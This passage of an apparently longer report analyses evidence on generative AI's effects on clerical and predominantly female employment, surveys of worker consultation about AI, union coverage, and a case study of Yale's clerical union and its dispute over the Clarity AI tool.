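The January paper's total of 6.1 million workers depends heavily on its cut-offs. The total covers ten occupations, and general office clerks alone account for 2.5 million. Their capacity score is 22, just below the cut-off of 25, and without them the total would be 3.6 million. Lowering the capacity cut-off to 20 would leave 2.3 million workers, while raising it to 30 would add receptionists and several smaller occupations, for a total of 7.4 million. Keeping it at 25 but counting only jobs with exposure above 50% would give 3.4 million.

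Under any of these choices, most of the workers in the group have clerical jobs, so the kind of work is much more certain than the number of workers. Clerical workers make up about 90% of the 6.1 million, and the rest include insurance sales agents and property appraisers. The Brookings version uses data from Lightcast, a labour market analytics firm, to estimate that 86% of the 6.1 million, or about 5.2 million, are women. Mark Muro, one of its authors, told CBS News that this reflects the jobs women do and not their competence.

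These workers make up between 2.4% and 6.9% of employment in each of 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas across the United States, and between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine areas out of ten. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Frankfort, Kentucky, where universities and government offices employ many clerical staff. If the main employer in such a town automates its offices, these workers may have few other employers to apply to.

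### Employment since generative AI

In October 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, published an analysis by Smith that compared employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. It left out the pandemic years in between. Smith used a large government household survey and scored 480 occupations from 0 to 3.5 on how far generative AI could do or help with their tasks. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a news report on the analysis, gives scores of 0.70 for construction labourers, 1.64 for bank tellers and 3.10 for software developers.

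Each extra point of exposure was associated with 6.3% more employment growth for men and 0.2% more for women. The differences were much larger among people without a degree.

| Education | Men, per point of exposure | Women, per point of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High-school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no four-year degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Four-year degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |

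These figures describe how employment changes differ between occupations for each point of exposure, not the overall change in employment in exposed jobs. If the number of women with a high-school diploma or less stayed the same in one occupation, Smith's estimate implies that it fell by about 18% in an occupation two points more exposed, since 0.905 × 0.905 = 0.82. The same calculation for men gives a rise of about 18%.

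Percentages also don't show how many people are affected. Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that men without degrees mostly work in jobs with low exposure, such as truck driving and construction, so their gains in exposed jobs apply to relatively few of them. Women with similar education are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. If an exposed occupation employed 10,000 of these men and 100,000 of these women, an 18% rise in the men's employment would add 1,800 men, while an 18% fall in the women's would remove 18,000 women.

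The figures also don't show that women are losing jobs overall. Arshad (2026) reports in *Women hold more U.S. jobs than men* that women account for nearly all recent US job growth. Total employment in the most exposed occupations also grew between Pew's two periods. These totals don't show which women are losing ground, or in which jobs.

### What else could produce the pattern

Smith found an association between exposure and employment growth, but many other things changed between 2019 and 2026. The analysis measures a single change for each occupation between two periods, so it cannot distinguish a decline that began in 2019 from one that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

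Older office technology could explain the slope Pew found. Online booking, automated phone menus and self-service payroll were reducing clerical work long before chatbots could write letters. *The Empirical Economics of AI*, Aguirre's survey of the evidence, cites research by Frank and colleagues showing that exposed occupations were already weakening before ChatGPT's release. Since women without degrees hold so many clerical jobs, a continuation of that decline would produce much the same slope.

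Remote work could do so too. A firm with half-empty offices needs fewer receptionists, and managers may hesitate to hire beginners they cannot train in person. Higher interest rates reduce borrowing and house sales, which leaves less work for staff who process loan applications. Both changes affect office work more than construction work, so they would look like effects of AI in any study that compares the two kinds of work.

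Rising education levels may matter as well. Suppose an office has ten secretaries, eight of them without degrees. If three of those eight retire over seven years and graduates replace them, the office still has ten secretaries, but only five without degrees. Pew's results are consistent with some of this, because the overall figure for women, +0.2%, is much better than the figures for women without degrees. If graduates are taking jobs that once required only a high-school diploma, the women who would have held those jobs are still worse off, although AI need not be the reason.

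The exposure scores are also uncertain. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three leading AI models rate the same tasks and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. The estimated effect on employment in US counties changed from a statistically significant fall to an insignificant rise, depending on which model's ratings were used.

### Payroll records and other evidence

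Monthly payroll records can show when a change in employment began. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP, a payroll company, use these records to follow 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. They found that employment growth among people aged 22 to 25 has declined in the most exposed occupations since late 2022. *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers tested whether interest rates, remote work, education or the technology sector could explain the decline, and that none fully did. These tests strengthen the case that AI is involved, but the researchers say the tests do not prove it.

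Other studies of the same young workers find causes besides AI. A New York Fed study attributes a large share of rising youth unemployment to remote work, and a St. Louis Fed analysis attributes most of the deterioration since 2023 to a general fall in job openings, with AI as a secondary factor.

The payroll data also differ from Pew's on gender. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, employment shrank by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% for young men, a gap of 2.0 percentage points. In the least exposed fifth, it grew by 1.3% for women and 2.7% for men, a gap of 1.4 points. If AI were the main cause of the gap, the gap should be close to zero in jobs that AI barely affects. The researchers conclude that young women fare worse mainly because more of them work in exposed occupations. The most exposed category includes 43.8% of young women and 32.4% of young men.

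The two studies can both be right. Pew's gap is widest among people without degrees, and its figures include workers of all ages, such as a 50-year-old secretary, whom a sample of 22-to-25-year-olds leaves out. If the payroll study is right about the cause, though, a young male receptionist faces nearly as much risk from AI as a woman in the same job.

Other studies have found little change in employment or pay so far. Aguirre's survey describes the overall effects as limited, with modest productivity gains that have not led to much displacement. But it also cites an analysis of 62 million résumés in which junior employment fell by 7.7% at firms that adopted generative AI, while senior employment did not. That would be consistent with employers hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing existing staff, and reduced hiring is much harder to see in national totals.

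In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in 11 highly exposed occupations, even though AI users were more likely than others to report that their work had been reorganised. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found no detectable effect of AI use on workers' tasks across 35 European countries. His data come from a survey of about 36,600 workers in 2024, when only 12% used generative AI for their job. With so few users, and with systems much weaker than today's, a large effect would have been surprising. His result is better evidence about the pace of change up to 2024 than about AI's eventual effects.

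### Who uses AI in the exposed jobs

In Henseke's survey, men used AI more than women did, and the gap was concentrated in the most exposed occupations, where AI could help most. The Danish researchers found that women in exposed occupations were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used generative AI for work. The gap persisted between colleagues in the same workplace who did similar tasks, so differences in the jobs men and women do cannot fully explain it.

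When explaining why they did not use AI, Danish women more often cited a need for training or doubts about the tool's usefulness, while men more often cited their employer's restrictions. Differences in confidence and training may therefore explain part of the gap. But Seo and Chung's evidence that evaluators judge women more harshly for using AI suggests that caution can also be sensible.

A newer American survey suggests a narrower gap. *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports that men and women now use chatbots at similar rates, but that men use them more often and women are more sceptical of AI's impact on their lives. The survey is not limited to people in exposed jobs, so it does not show that the gap Henseke found has closed.

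Nobody has established that the gap in use explains the gap in employment. A worker's skill with AI offers little protection if her employer automates the whole job. Growth in AI jobs won't easily offset such losses for women, who made up only 26% of US hires into AI occupations in 2025, according to LinkedIn figures that Adkins cites.

Henseke found that people in exposed occupations were more likely to use AI if they had a say in decisions at their workplace. Firms that listen to staff may differ in other ways, such as being better managed, so the survey can't show that having a say leads people to use AI. Still, the finding is evidence against the assumption that giving exposed workers more influence would mainly slow adoption.

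## How often workers are asked

Most figures on how often employers consult staff about AI come from surveys that unions or campaign groups ran or paid for. The results vary widely, partly because the questions differ, and few of the samples represent the whole workforce.

### Surveys of workers

*The uneven transition* (2026), by the polling firm Ipsos, has the best sample: 1,000 working Danes who matched the workforce by sex, age, region and company size. Connected Women in AI, a network that wants more women in the field, commissioned the survey. Of those surveyed, 55% had never been invited to take part in decisions about AI at their workplace. Only 45% had AI tools from their employer, so some of the 55% may work in places where there was nothing to decide yet.

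Organise, a UK platform where workers campaign together, asked more directly in November 2025, "How much say do you feel you have in decisions about AI at work?" In its *Worker power in the AI era* (2025), 51.5% answered "none", which the questionnaire explained as finding out afterwards, and 22.2% answered "not much". Only 9.1% said someone asks for their views, and 8.1% said they take part in decisions. Another 9.1% were not sure.

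Organise reports 2,000 respondents, but these five percentages are exactly what 99 answers would produce (51, 22, 9, 9 and 8). A sample of 2,000 could give the same percentages by coincidence, but the results of two other questions match 89 and 186 answers just as closely, so it is more likely that only a small number of respondents answered these questions. With 99 answers, 51.5% would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way, even in a random sample. Organise describes its respondents as representative, but all of them had joined a platform for improving their working lives.

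The Australian Services Union is closer to the jobs at issue because it represents white-collar staff, most of them women. Page (2026) reports in *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* that 78.5% of respondents to the union's latest survey, from November 2026, use AI at work, up from 73% a year earlier. Of the respondents, 33.2% reported consultation about AI and 32.5% reported training. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions.

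A year earlier, the same union reported that more than 80% of white-collar workers had not been offered AI training or consultation, according to Gramenz in *Workers call for support, training as AI 'irresistible'*. If the two surveys asked the same question, consultation became much more common within a year, but the earlier figure may combine two questions. The union still describes consultation as low. A press release calling for tougher regulation of AI in workplaces, distributed by Medianet (2026), gives a similar figure from another Australian survey, in which 31% said they had some or a lot of influence.

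*How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) reports a survey of 1,634 union members in the United States by the polling firm YouGov in January and February 2025. In the survey, 38% agreed with the statement "I have meaningful input into how technology is used at my job" and 34% disagreed, but the most common single answer was "strongly disagree". The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that favours stronger bargaining rights, published the results.

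| Survey | Respondents | What counts as having a say | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, Denmark | 1,000 workers | An invitation to take part in decisions | 45% at most |
| Organise, UK | 2,000 reported, probably 99 for this question | Views asked for, or part in decisions | 17% |
| Australian Services Union | Not stated | Consultation | 33% |
| Hertel-Fernandez, US | 1,634 union members | Meaningful input on technology of any kind | 38% |

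In all four surveys, no more than half of workers reported having a say. The exact shares matter less, because the questions covered different things. A worker who answered a staff questionnaire about a chatbot might report being consulted but deny having "meaningful input".

### What employers report

Surveys of employers could correct any bias in these figures, but they tend to cover other subjects. EY's *Australian CEOs prioritise reskilling over job cuts as AI adoption accelerates* (2026) reports that 44% of Australian chief executives put large-scale reskilling first among the ways AI will change their workforce. Its main findings cover training, investment and regulation, not consultation. They don't contradict the Australian union's low figure for training, because the executives were describing plans, while the workers were describing what had happened so far.

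British pay statistics give an indirect reason to think that surveys of workers miss some consultation that takes place through representatives. Employers report that a collective agreement sets the pay for 39.9% of jobs, while only 26.1% of employees say that an agreement between their employer and a union affects their pay and conditions. The definitions differ slightly, but the Department for Business and Trade's *Trade union membership, UK, 1995 to 2025* (2026) suggests that some employees may not know how their terms are set. Employees who do not know that an agreement sets their pay could easily be unaware that their manager has discussed software with a union official.

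Many workers also choose whether to use AI. In a survey for Groundwork, a US policy group, Ipsos (2026) asked 512 Americans who regularly use AI at work why they do so. Half (51%) said they used it only or mostly by choice, 14% said only or mostly because their employer required it, and 34% said it was a mixture of the two. The survey covered only people who use AI themselves, so it would have left out a receptionist who had no choice about her employer installing an automated phone line.

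### Who gets an invitation

The Danish survey's table breaks down by age and sex the share of respondents who had not been invited to take part in decisions about AI.

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 40% | 36% |
| 31–48 | 62% | 56% |
| 49–66 | 72% | 63% |

Age makes a much larger difference than sex. The oldest women are 32 percentage points more likely to be left out than the youngest women, and the oldest men are 27 points more likely than the youngest men. Within each age group, the gap between women and men is at most nine points. If the six groups were about the same size, each would have about 167 people, and a gap between any two would need to be about 10 points to rule out chance. None of the three gaps between women and men is that large, but all three are in the same direction, and together they are just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

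Older workers also find it harder to get another job, so the people with the most to lose from a bad decision were the least likely to take part in it. Many of them also could not judge how their employer was handling AI. In the oldest group, 47% of women and 32% of men said they didn't know how satisfied they were with their workplace's handling of it.

This does not establish that employers pass over women because they are women. The published results don't compare people in the same occupation, and older women may more often work in jobs where AI has had little effect. Asked what most prevents AI from being useful in their work, 36% of older women said it was not relevant to their tasks.

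### Whether employers disclose monitoring

Few American workers say that their employer even informs them when AI monitors their work. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, polled 1,588 people in April 2026. Its *New Polling* reports that 7% of those in work said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors their work, and 70% said it had not. Almost everyone, 94%, thought workers should know.

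The federation presents this as a 10-to-1 gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them. But the 70% must include people whose employers don't use AI to monitor anyone and so had nothing to disclose. In an earlier survey of 1,273 US workers, conducted by Hertel-Fernandez in 2024, 37% reported that their employer electronically monitored their productivity. If all of that monitoring involved AI, the 7% who were told would be about one in five of those monitored. If half of it did, they would be nearly two in five. Both shares are low, but well above one in ten.

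Employers report more monitoring than workers do. Hertel-Fernandez cites an OECD survey in which 90% of US managers said their firms used software to monitor staff. In the 2024 survey, 69% of workers reported any electronic monitoring. A firm that tracks only its drivers would count toward the managers' figure, while its office staff would not count toward the workers' figure. Even so, a gap this large suggests that some workers do not know what their employer records.

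### Clauses in union contracts

A collective agreement can oblige an employer to keep a promise to inform workers. Hertel-Fernandez asked union members whether their contract required their employer to take any of six measures on electronic monitoring and automated tools for tracking workers. These included notifying staff before introducing such tools, limiting the data collected and letting workers dispute decisions based on the data.

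Thirty-eight percent of members knew of at least one clause in their contract. The most common was a duty to notify workers, which 23% reported, while 12% reported a right to correct data. Another 42% said they didn't know what their contract contained, so the true share with a clause could be between 38% and 80% if everyone else answered correctly.

Among members who remembered when their union last negotiated, 51.5% of those with contracts from 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36.0% of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. This is odd, because employers had much less AI to bargain over in 2021. Some members may have been thinking of older rules, such as limits on cameras or vehicle tracking, and others may have guessed.

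On a scale from 1 to 5, members who reported a clause rated their agreement that they had input into technology 1.03 points higher on average than other members did. After Hertel-Fernandez adjusted for personal characteristics, sector and union, the difference was 0.75 points, which is still large for that scale.

Hertel-Fernandez says that this relationship is not causal, and members with clauses might feel more influential for other reasons. A strong union can win a clause and also get its members heard. Members were about seven percentage points more likely to report a clause if their union had prepared to strike during the last negotiations, and the difference was about the same if it had invited members to bargaining sessions. An employer that already listens to its staff may also be more willing to sign such a clause. And people who follow union business are more likely both to know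 about a clause and to feel that they have a voice, so two colleagues under the same contract could answer differently.

A better study would follow the same workplaces before and after they adopt a clause, and compare them with similar workplaces without one. It would also need to cover job losses. All six clauses concern monitoring and the use of data, so an employer could comply with every one of them and still replace half its clerks. Under the four tests, such clauses may give members information, but they do not put effects on jobs on the agenda.

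### Training, encouragement and expertise

Workers who have never used an AI system will find it harder to question a manager's plans for one. Harvard's Shorenstein Center surveyed 5,403 US adults for *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026). Employed women were less likely than employed men to report access to AI training, mentorship or encouragement to use AI at work. Both women and men who had this support used AI more and were more confident with it.

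The Danish survey found the same pattern. Two in three employees whose managers actively encouraged them to use AI did so daily, while three in five of those without any encouragement never used it. Managers actively encouraged about a quarter of the youngest workers but only one in eighteen of the oldest women. But managers may encourage people who are already keen on AI, which would explain part of the difference in use.

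Women are also less visible as experts on the subject. In the Shorenstein Center's sample of news, journalists cited men as experts 4.3 times as often as women and named men in headlines 14.6 times as often. The first ratio makes women about 19% of the experts, compared with 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, according to the ILO. Journalists tend to quote company heads and senior researchers, and fewer women hold those posts, which probably explains much of the gap. The gap still affects which questions reach the public, because executives are more likely to debate the race between AI companies than payroll departments.

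An employer that fills an AI working group with the people who sound most confident will end up with more men than differences in knowledge justify. IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that more than half of the men in the Harvard survey claimed to recognise senior figures in AI whom the researchers had made up. The gap between the sexes was much smaller in factual knowledge than in confidence. Park found a similar difference in confidence, with 22% of men and 15% of women extremely or very confident in using chatbots.

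### Whom unions cover

Whether workers have a union to negotiate how AI is introduced depends on the country and the job. In the United States, collective agreements covered 11.6% of male workers and 10.9% of female workers in 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). The closest British figures by sex are for union membership, not coverage, and the rate is higher among women.

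| 2025 | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Men who are union members | 10.4% | 19.6% |
| Women who are union members | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Women's share of employees | 48% | about 50% |
| Women's share of union members | 46% | 56% |

Women's share of union members is about 0.96 times their share of employees in the United States and 1.13 times in the United Kingdom, so by this measure they are slightly underrepresented in American unions and overrepresented in British ones. The gap between men and women in the United States used to be much larger. In 1983, 24.7% of men and 14.6% of women were members. In Britain, women's lead shrank in 2025, when men accounted for 80% of the rise in membership, according to the TUC, the federation of British unions.

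Most of the women in these unions do not have the most exposed jobs. In the United Kingdom, 22.4% of all employees belong to a union, compared with 12.7% of full-time and 14.7% of part-time workers in sales and customer service, a group that includes call-centre agents. In the United States, 2.5% of sales workers are union members, compared with 32.5% of teachers, librarians and others in education.

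Clerical staff work in every industry, so a single figure for them would hide large differences between employers. Among all US workers, 32.9% of those in the public sector are union members, compared with 1.2% in insurance and 0.8% in finance. A city hall clerk is therefore much more likely to have a union than a clerk who processes insurance claims. Similarly, in Britain, collective agreements set pay for 90.5% of jobs in public administration and defence, but 19.5% in the private sector.

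Union membership varies more with education among British women than among British men. About 31% of women with a degree are union members, compared with about 16% of women without any qualifications, while the figures for men are 21% and 16%. Among American women, employment in exposed occupations has lagged most for those without degrees. If the British pattern holds for them too, a union that reports mostly women members may still have few members among the women most at risk.

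Membership also does not guarantee that a union will bargain over AI. Men in Hertel-Fernandez's survey were more likely than women to report contract clauses on automated management. Part of the gap may arise because women belong to different unions. About 18% of members of the National Education Association, a teachers' union, reported a clause, compared with 46% in the United Auto Workers, though only 43 of its members answered. The Service Employees International Union, which represents many care workers, had the highest share at 54.5%, so a large female membership does not rule out such clauses. The gap may also be partly due to men claiming to know their contracts as readily as they claimed to recognise executives who don't exist.

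## Clerical workers at Yale University

Few workers in American banks and insurance companies have a union, but most clerical and technical staff at Yale University in New Haven, Connecticut, do. Local 34, a branch of the union UNITE HERE, represents 3,933 of them, including administrative assistants, clinical receptionists and research assistants. Nearly 80% of its members are women, according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026), an article in the labour-movement paper People's World. Their contract has a clause on new technology, so if a contract can give exposed office workers a say over AI, it should do so at Yale.

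### The arrival of Clarity

In August 2024 Yale's provost and chief academic officer, Scott Strobel, acted on the recommendations of a task force and committed more than $150 million to AI. A Microsoft-sponsored article in EDUCAUSE Review (2024) describes the task force's members as faculty and campus leaders working under the provost. Yale Daily News, the student newspaper, reported that the money was meant to provide more of the processors that AI runs on, widen access to AI tools, expand support for research and education, and increase collaboration between disciplines.

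In late 2024 Yale released its own tool, Clarity, which gives staff and students access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through a Yale interface. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *Q&A*, Yale's president, Maurie McInnis, called fluency with AI "a skill everyone will need". In 2025 Yale ran a campaign to encourage its use, with "Prompt-A-Thons" at which IT staff practised drafting communications plans and budget proposals with AI.

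Yale says that using AI is voluntary, but several members of Local 34-UNITE HERE describe something closer to a requirement in the union's *Artificial University*, published in October 2026. Dana Greene, a senior administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, had to attend an AI training meeting in October 2025. At every second team meeting after that, her manager encouraged staff to use AI, and she told Greene to ask Clarity about travel policy before coming to her with questions. The union points out that Yale hasn't settled who is responsible for a costly booking error if Clarity gets the policy wrong. An anonymous worker in the fundraising office said that by April 2025 AI use had become "a mandatory and non-negotiable part of my job", and quoted a job advertisement that asked for skill with the university's AI platforms.

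The union chose these accounts during contract talks, so they can't show how common the pressure is. But they contain details Yale could check, such as the date of a meeting and the wording of an advertisement.

### Posts that disappear without a dismissal

Tamera Sternberger, who also works in fundraising, still has her job but has lost much of the work it involved. She used to spend weeks drafting and revising email appeals to donors, which she told Deminne was at least half of her work. Her managers now produce the drafts with AI, and she organises events, moving equipment and setting up rooms. With Clarity, managers, who are outside the union, now do writing that a union member used to do.

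When someone in that position leaves, a manager may see little reason to fill the post. Local 34 calls it "passive automation" when employers use AI to get more administrative work done and do not replace people who quit or retire. If two of an office's ten assistants retire and AI drafts enough of the letters for the other eight to manage, the office has cut a fifth of its clerical posts without laying anyone off.

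The union's best protections at Yale begin with a layoff. The current contract, the *Memorandum of Agreement* (2022) between Yale University and UNITE HERE Locals 34 and 35, provides for very different responses to similar losses.

| What happens | What the contract provides |
|---|---|
| Yale lays off a union member | 90 days' notice, a joint review of the reasons, a search for another post at Yale, then a pool for temporary work |
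| Yale leaves a vacant post unfilled | A joint committee for the central campus may discuss it and pass it to a higher board |
| Yale plans technology likely to cut posts or substantially change jobs | An attempt at 90 days' notice, and talks on the effects if the union asks |
| Yale plans other major technology used across several units | A meeting with the union beforehand, and training |

The checklist for a layoff includes the question "Has technology replaced a need for the Staff Member?", but nobody has to answer it when a post falls vacant. The contract may still offer some protection, because its technology clause covers a "reduction" of staff as well as their displacement. An arbitrator could read that to include posts that Yale expects to cut as people leave.

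### Counting the union's losses

Local 34 supports its argument with its own membership records. They show a fall, but from a high point.

| Date | Local 34 |
|---|---|
| 2009 | 3,400 |
| 2021 | 3,700 |
| April 2025 | 4,112 |
| October 2026 | 3,933 |

The two older figures come from UNITE HERE's *Yale Workers Reach Early Historic Settlement* (2009) and Yale Daily News' *After months of negotiations, Yale’s unions ratify five-year contracts* (2021). The union's count fell by 179, or 4.4%, from 4,112 in April 2025 to 3,933 in October 2026, when it was still 233 higher than in 2021. The 2025 and 2026 figures may not be quite comparable, because the first counts members and the second counts workers the union represents. If some of those workers are not members, membership fell by more than 179.

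The union surveyed its members in March 2025 to prepare for bargaining. Of the 2,455 who replied, 719, or 29%, said their department used AI or automation. About 60% of members replied, which is a good response rate, but the true share could still be anywhere from 17%, if none of the others worked in such a department, to 58%, if all of them did.

The question also covered any kind of "automation", so a department with an old self-service payroll system might count. Respondents described their department, so we learn little about their own work. The survey took place before the 2025 campaign and well before the October 2026 report, so the share using AI is probably much higher today.

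### What else could have shrunk the union

Budget pressure is the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation. Congress raised the tax on Yale's investment gains from 1.4% to 8%, which the university expects to cost $300 million a year from July 2026, according to Connecticut Public (2025). Yale froze hiring in the summer of 2025, citing the tax and other federal cuts, according to *Yale Prepares for Cost-Cutting Due to Trump Tax Bill* (Sokoloff, 2025).

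The freeze lasted 90 days. If members were leaving at 10% a year, it would have left about 103 posts empty, more than half of the loss of 179. At just over 17% a year, it would account for the whole loss. Yale lifted the freeze on 1 October 2025 but warned that the backlog would take months to clear. Chief Investment Officer's *Endowment Tax Increase Will Have ‘Significant Impact’ on Yale Finances* quotes Strobel's message to the university: "Each vacancy represents a potential cost-saving opportunity."

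The union describes the same practice as that sentence does, but gives a different motive. In December 2025 senior officials said they hoped to make most staff cuts through attrition, though layoffs might be necessary (Yale Alumni Magazine, *Campus Clips*). Some layoffs seem to have followed, since CT People Before Profits (2026), an activist blog, reported in June that grievances about them were mounting. If each of the 179 posts cost Yale $100,000 a year, leaving them all empty would save about $18 million, or 6% of the new tax bill, so Yale would be under pressure to cut staff even without a chatbot.

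Several other explanations are weaker, or harder to judge:

- Deminne mentions a retirement incentive in April 2026. The one Yale had announced in 2025 was for managerial and professional staff, who are outside Local 34, so it could explain the fall only if clerical staff could take it too.
- Lost research funding probably played little part at first. Higher Ed Dive put grant and contract income at $1.3 billion in fiscal 2025, up nearly 7%.
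- Contractors may have taken some of the work. The New Journal's *Labor at the Library* (2021) described Yale giving library work to non-union workers, and the 2022 contract set up a committee on the practice.
- The peak itself may be a little high. Yale and the union agreed to finish a review by January 2025 that could move some professional posts into Local 34, just before membership reached 4,112.

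The timing also points to the budget, more than AI, as the cause of the fall in membership. Membership was still growing months after Clarity came out, and it fell once Yale stopped hiring. A union member at a rally on 14 October 2026 said she was doing work that used to belong to three people and felt constant pressure to use Clarity to cope. In her account, the empty posts seem to have come before the AI. Even so, AI can help make a one-summer saving permanent, because a manager who gets through a hiring freeze with Clarity may never ask for the post back.

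Local 34 also reports that AI has sometimes made work less efficient and introduced errors. AI could still be replacing staff, but only if managers leave posts empty because they expect savings, and the remaining staff do the extra work when those savings don't materialize.

The union's records could help separate the explanations, because they show which departments reported AI or automation in March 2025, before the union began to shrink. If those departments have since lost more posts than others with similar budget cuts, the case for passive automation would be much stronger. Until somebody makes that comparison, the evidence shows that AI changed some jobs at Yale and that the union shrank, more likely because of the budget than because of AI.

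### The clause and the grievance

Local 34 says Yale broke a legal duty to involve clerical and technical workers in the introduction of AI. According to Deminne, the union complains that Yale never gave it the 90 days' notice in the technology clause. Under that clause, Yale "will endeavor to give the Union at least ninety (90) days' notice", so it is only obliged to try.

The union's argument requires that Clarity be a technological change under the contract, and that Yale had reason to expect it would cut posts or substantially change jobs. The first condition is easy to meet, since the definition includes software and automation. For the second, the contract counts a significant change in how people do their work, and Sternberger's account would be a good example of such a change if it is accurate.

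Yale's reply that AI use is voluntary is relevant to the second step, because a university might not expect an optional tool to change anybody's job much. But it does not address Sternberger's case, since her work changed because her managers chose to use AI. It also does not address the last row of the first table. Even if Yale expected no effect on jobs, it had promised to meet the union before introducing significant technology across several units, and the contract's example of such technology is Workday's payroll-type software.

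The union has filed a grievance, a formal complaint under the contract, which may go to arbitration. As of mid-October 2026 there was no ruling. The union can take only the effects of a change to an arbitrator, and Yale "retains the right to implement the change" if talks fail. Even if the union wins, an arbitrator could not order Yale to withdraw Clarity, but might order retraining or another remedy for those affected.

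### What American law requires

Yale is a private employer, so the National Labor Relations Act requires it to bargain in good faith with its workers' unions over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Even after sixty years of computers in offices, it is not fully clear whether that includes a decision to automate.

In Fibreboard v. NLRB (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before it replaced its maintenance staff with a contractor's employees who did the same work. In First National Maintenance (1981), a case about closing part of a business, the Court set a narrower test for decisions that eliminate jobs for business reasons, requiring bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court expressly left automation to be judged on the facts of each case.

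A union would therefore compare an AI system to the contractor in Fibreboard, since both do the employees' work for less money. An employer would say that choosing its technology is part of deciding how to run the business. An AI system that answers routine questions fits the union's comparison quite well. Clarity is harder to classify, because staff and managers use it for many things and perhaps nobody has decided that it should replace anyone.

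The duty to bargain over effects is firmer. The Court said in 1981 that this bargaining must happen "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time", which in practice means early enough to make a difference. The two sides can bargain over severance, transfers, retraining and the workload of those who remain. The employer may go ahead once it has bargained in good faith and the two sides have reached an impasse.

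A contract can change these defaults. Many include a management-rights clause, in which the union accepts that the employer may decide certain matters alone. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act, began asking only whether a clause's wording covered the employer's action. In December 2024 it went back to requiring that the union had clearly and unmistakably given up its right to bargain. The Yale clause would probably pass either test on the decision to introduce a technology, since it explicitly reserves that decision to Yale. In return, the union got notice, a demonstration of the technology on request, and arbitration over the effects.

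All of this is poorly suited to slow attrition. A union usually has six months to file a charge with the Board, counted from when it learns of the violation or should have. A dismissal has a clear date, but when one manager decides in March not to fill a post and another does the same in July, the union may need a year of membership records to notice that anything has happened.

### Reform proposals and the case against them

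Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders argue in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (Economic Policy Institute, 30 November 2026) that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that they need unions to turn that knowledge into protection. The institute, a Washington think tank, published the brief with the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute and two other groups. Poydock and Sanders point out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, and they want Congress to strengthen bargaining through bills like the PRO Act. The PRO Act would fine employers who violate workers' rights, stop them from permanently replacing strikers, and send deadlocked first contracts to arbitration. The House of Representatives passed versions of it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not.

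The PRO Act would help most where workers have no union yet, as in nearly all of banking and insurance. It would do less for Local 34, which has had contracts for decades. The bill's ban on replacing strikers would give the local more bargaining power, but the bill does not give unions a general right to bargain over the decision to automate.

Better contract language may not be enough either. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) lists among its recent successes an agreement at Eastern Illinois University that no union post "shall be eliminated through layoffs" as a direct result of generative AI. Passive automation involves no layoffs, so a university could honour this agreement and still shrink its workforce.

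Employers' groups object to the whole approach. Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with close ties to the technology industry, said that the AFL-CIO's attempts to limit AI would slow wage and economic growth, and that unions should instead press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He said that technology had ended jobs before, such as that of the lift operator, and that society had gained. Yale could add that it has to find $300 million a year, and that saving on administration would leave more money for students and research.

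Atkinson's growth argument is strong for the economy as a whole, and a rule that froze every vacant post would be expensive. But his remedy, help for displaced workers, works badly at Yale because it goes to people who have lost a job. Leaving a post empty harms the colleagues who take on the extra work and the applicant who never saw an advertisement, and neither would qualify.

### Yale under the four tests

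The four aims of Yale's 2024 commitment did not include effects on jobs, so the plan failed the scope test at the start, although the technology clause covers job reductions and changes. The union has since forced the subject onto the agenda. Glesby (2026), in *Yale labor unions push for AI protections*, reported that Yale's approach had left its unions alarmed about the future of human labour there.

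Faculty sat on the task force, whose recommendations led to a tool for administrative work as well as research. As far as the published descriptions show, clerical staff did not. Faculty members' greater knowledge of AI justifies giving them more seats, but not leaving out the people who would use the tool for travel bookings and donor letters. The union takes part in contract talks, but those come after the decisions about funding and software.

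On paper, the union has more than a right to be consulted, because Yale must negotiate effects on request, but Yale does not need the union's agreement. The union says Yale did not even give it notice, which is the first step, and an arbitrator may have to decide whether that is true.

The closest comparison is with Local 35, which represents Yale's service and maintenance workers and signed the same 2022 agreement. Yale has a one-for-one replacement obligation for facilities jobs, and it agreed to advertise posts that workers vacated under a retirement incentive. The two sides disagreed over what the obligation meant, and Local 35 put its grievances on hold for 18 months while they looked for a solution. Still, a rule like this would stop passive automation, and Local 34 has nothing like it. Someone has to be on shift to run a boiler, which may justify part of the difference, but it would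 not justify giving one group a rule about empty posts and the other only a committee to discuss them.

Nothing published so far shows that Yale changed its plans for Clarity because of the union, so the case fails the effect test for now. The contract expires on 17 January 2027, and the talks to replace it cover AI, among other subjects.

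## Call-centre staff at Commonwealth Bank of Australia

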